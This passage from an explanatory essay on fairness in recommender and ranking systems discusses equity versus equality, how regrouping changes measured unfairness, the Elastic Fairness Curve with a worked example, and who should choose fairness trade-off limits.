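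The fair shares are open to dispute because equal treatment may not benefit everyone equally. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, give the example of online shops, where new brands often want to be seen and established ones care more about sales. They calculate each seller's gain by weighting views and purchases specifically for that seller, and call a ranking fair if each seller's gain is proportional to what that seller expects. Equal exposure is a special case. Someone still has to decide which expectations are reasonable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Students' needs would raise similar questions, since a recommendation is worth little to someone who can't take the course before graduating.

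Redrawing the groups can create unfairness without changing any list. Under the fair plan with the lowest loss, 14 of the 40 women see programming and unfairness is zero. Suppose that 20 of the women are transfer students and that none of them see programming. If the department counts the two sets of women separately, each should have seven of the 35 programming recommendations, so the same lists now have 14% unfairness. Finer groups reveal more of these patterns, but they also make the measure noisier. Publishing the results for several reasonable groupings shows how much the measured unfairness depends on the grouping.

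### One fairness measure can favour one algorithm

Algorithms tend to do well on the measures they optimize, so a comparison on one measure may be weak evidence of which algorithm is fairer in general. In Do and colleagues' music experiment, their method did best when they measured inequality with the Gini index, but the rival that penalizes the standard deviation did best when they used that measure instead. Similarly, Polyzou's full search did best under the L2 norm but got stuck under the maximum.

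Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, compare algorithms on a whole family of measures. Their measures concern groups of items, such as games from the same publisher, and use each group's share of the total utility:

```
f(t) = sign(1 − t) × ( Σ_g share_g^(1 − t) )^(1/t)
```

The Elastic Fairness Curve plots f against t, and a higher f means a fairer result. f depends mostly on the richest group when t is very negative, and mostly on the poorest when t is large and positive. As t approaches 0, the formula approaches a measure based on entropy. The name comes from tax theory, where elasticity determines how much of a tax sellers pass on to buyers. Similarly, making a recommender fairer to items puts part of the burden on users, because their lists become less accurate.

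Suppose that one algorithm gives four groups shares of 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, and another gives them 35%, 35%, 25% and 5%:

| t | Shares 55, 15, 15, 15 | Shares 35, 35, 25, 5 | Perfect equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | 1.8 | **2.9** | 4 |
| −1 | 2.7 | **3.2** | 4 |
| 0 | 3.3 | **3.4** | 4 |
| 2 | **−4.7** | −5.5 | −4 |
| Towards +∞ | **−6.7** | −20 | −4 |

The first algorithm is better at protecting the poorest group, and the second is better at limiting the richest. Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast on data from Steam, a games platform, when they adjusted several algorithms to keep ranking quality near 99% of the original. P-MMF mainly helped poor groups, while CPFair mainly limited rich ones. Their method, ElasticRank, did best along the whole curve.

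Xu and colleagues also condense the curve into one number, the area under it from t = −49 to t = 51. This brings back the problem the curve was meant to solve. For t below 1, f stays between 1 and the number of groups, but for t above 1 it can fall without limit as the poorest group's share approaches zero. The area therefore depends mostly on the poorest groups. In the example above, the first algorithm would have a much better area, despite doing worse on every measure in the top half of the table. Xu and colleagues also designed ElasticRank to score well on this area, so its lead at each point of the curve is more convincing than its lead in area.

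The curve can't show levelling down, because halving every group's utility leaves the shares unchanged. Comparisons therefore need to hold ranking quality fixed, as Xu and colleagues did.

One could draw a similar curve for FaiREO by holding quality loss fixed and varying the norm that combines the groups' unfairness. Suppose one method leaves three groups with unfairness of 8%, 1% and 1%, and another leaves each with 6%. If we average the l-th powers and take the l-th root, the first method has the lower combined unfairness up to l = 3, and the second has the lower from l = 4. The curve would show a department that its choice of method depends on how much extra weight it gives to the worst-affected group.

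### Choosing a point

Even with accurate scores and agreed measures, a trade-off curve doesn't determine which point to use. Setting α = 0.5 gives a percentage point of unfairness the same weight as a percentage point of quality loss, but this isn't neutral, because the size of a percentage point of quality loss depends on the score scale. If adding a constant to every score doubled the total, the same α would allow twice as large a drop in score for each point of unfairness removed.

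*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) shows that we can learn little from a fairness weight alone. The paper works out which settings different stakeholders would choose if each maximized its preferred kind of fairness while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. The setting for public safety advocates had a fairness weight of 1 and an accuracy of 94.25%. The setting for civil rights organisations had a weight of 3 but a higher accuracy, 96.1%, because it used a different fairness measure.

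A limit such as the five-point tolerance is also easier to check than a weight. If a department promises students that no group will lose more than 3% of its score, anyone with the results can see whether it kept the promise. On the pooled frontier plotted earlier, that limit selects the point with a 3% loss and 8% unfairness.

But a percentage limit on score loss also depends on the scale of the scores, and few students would know what 3% of a score means to them. A clearer promise would be that at most one of a student's five recommendations will change and that the new course will come from their original top ten. A small change in the limit can also have a large effect. Lowering it from 3% to 2.9% would move the department to the point with a 2% loss and raise unfairness from 8% to 12%.

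It helps to look at the curve before setting a limit. In a lending example from *First-See-Then-Design*, policies with separate rules for each group could do nearly as much as possible for the worst-off group while keeping about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. Making the groups' utilities equal left the lender with less than 75%. Someone who demanded equality without seeing these figures might not have realised how much utility the lender would lose. But an institution that sees the curve first can choose a limit that justifies the result it already wanted. It can reduce this risk by publishing the whole curve and its reasons for the limit.

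Researchers often let the operator choose the fairness weight. Do and colleagues leave it to the operator because the right balance depends on the application. A department knows which courses lead to jobs, what the law requires and which students need help, and it can change its choice if circumstances change. A researcher who built a fixed weight into the software would lack this knowledge and would not be responsible for the consequences.

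Operators have their own interests. A department may prefer the point with the least quality loss, or choose the groups and targets that make its lists look fairest. The 11 transfer students at Minnesota could bear much of the loss without any say in the decision. The Meta case also shows that a company can satisfy an agreed measure while fewer people see the opportunities the measure was meant to protect.

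These arguments apply to different decisions. The department's staff are well suited to run the sweep, check the solver and choose among points that meet the agreed limits. They should not decide alone which groups count, what share each should receive or how much any group may lose, because those decisions determine who ends up worse off. A committee that includes students from the affected groups could make them, if it sees each group's results and can reopen the decision when there is new evidence about the scores.
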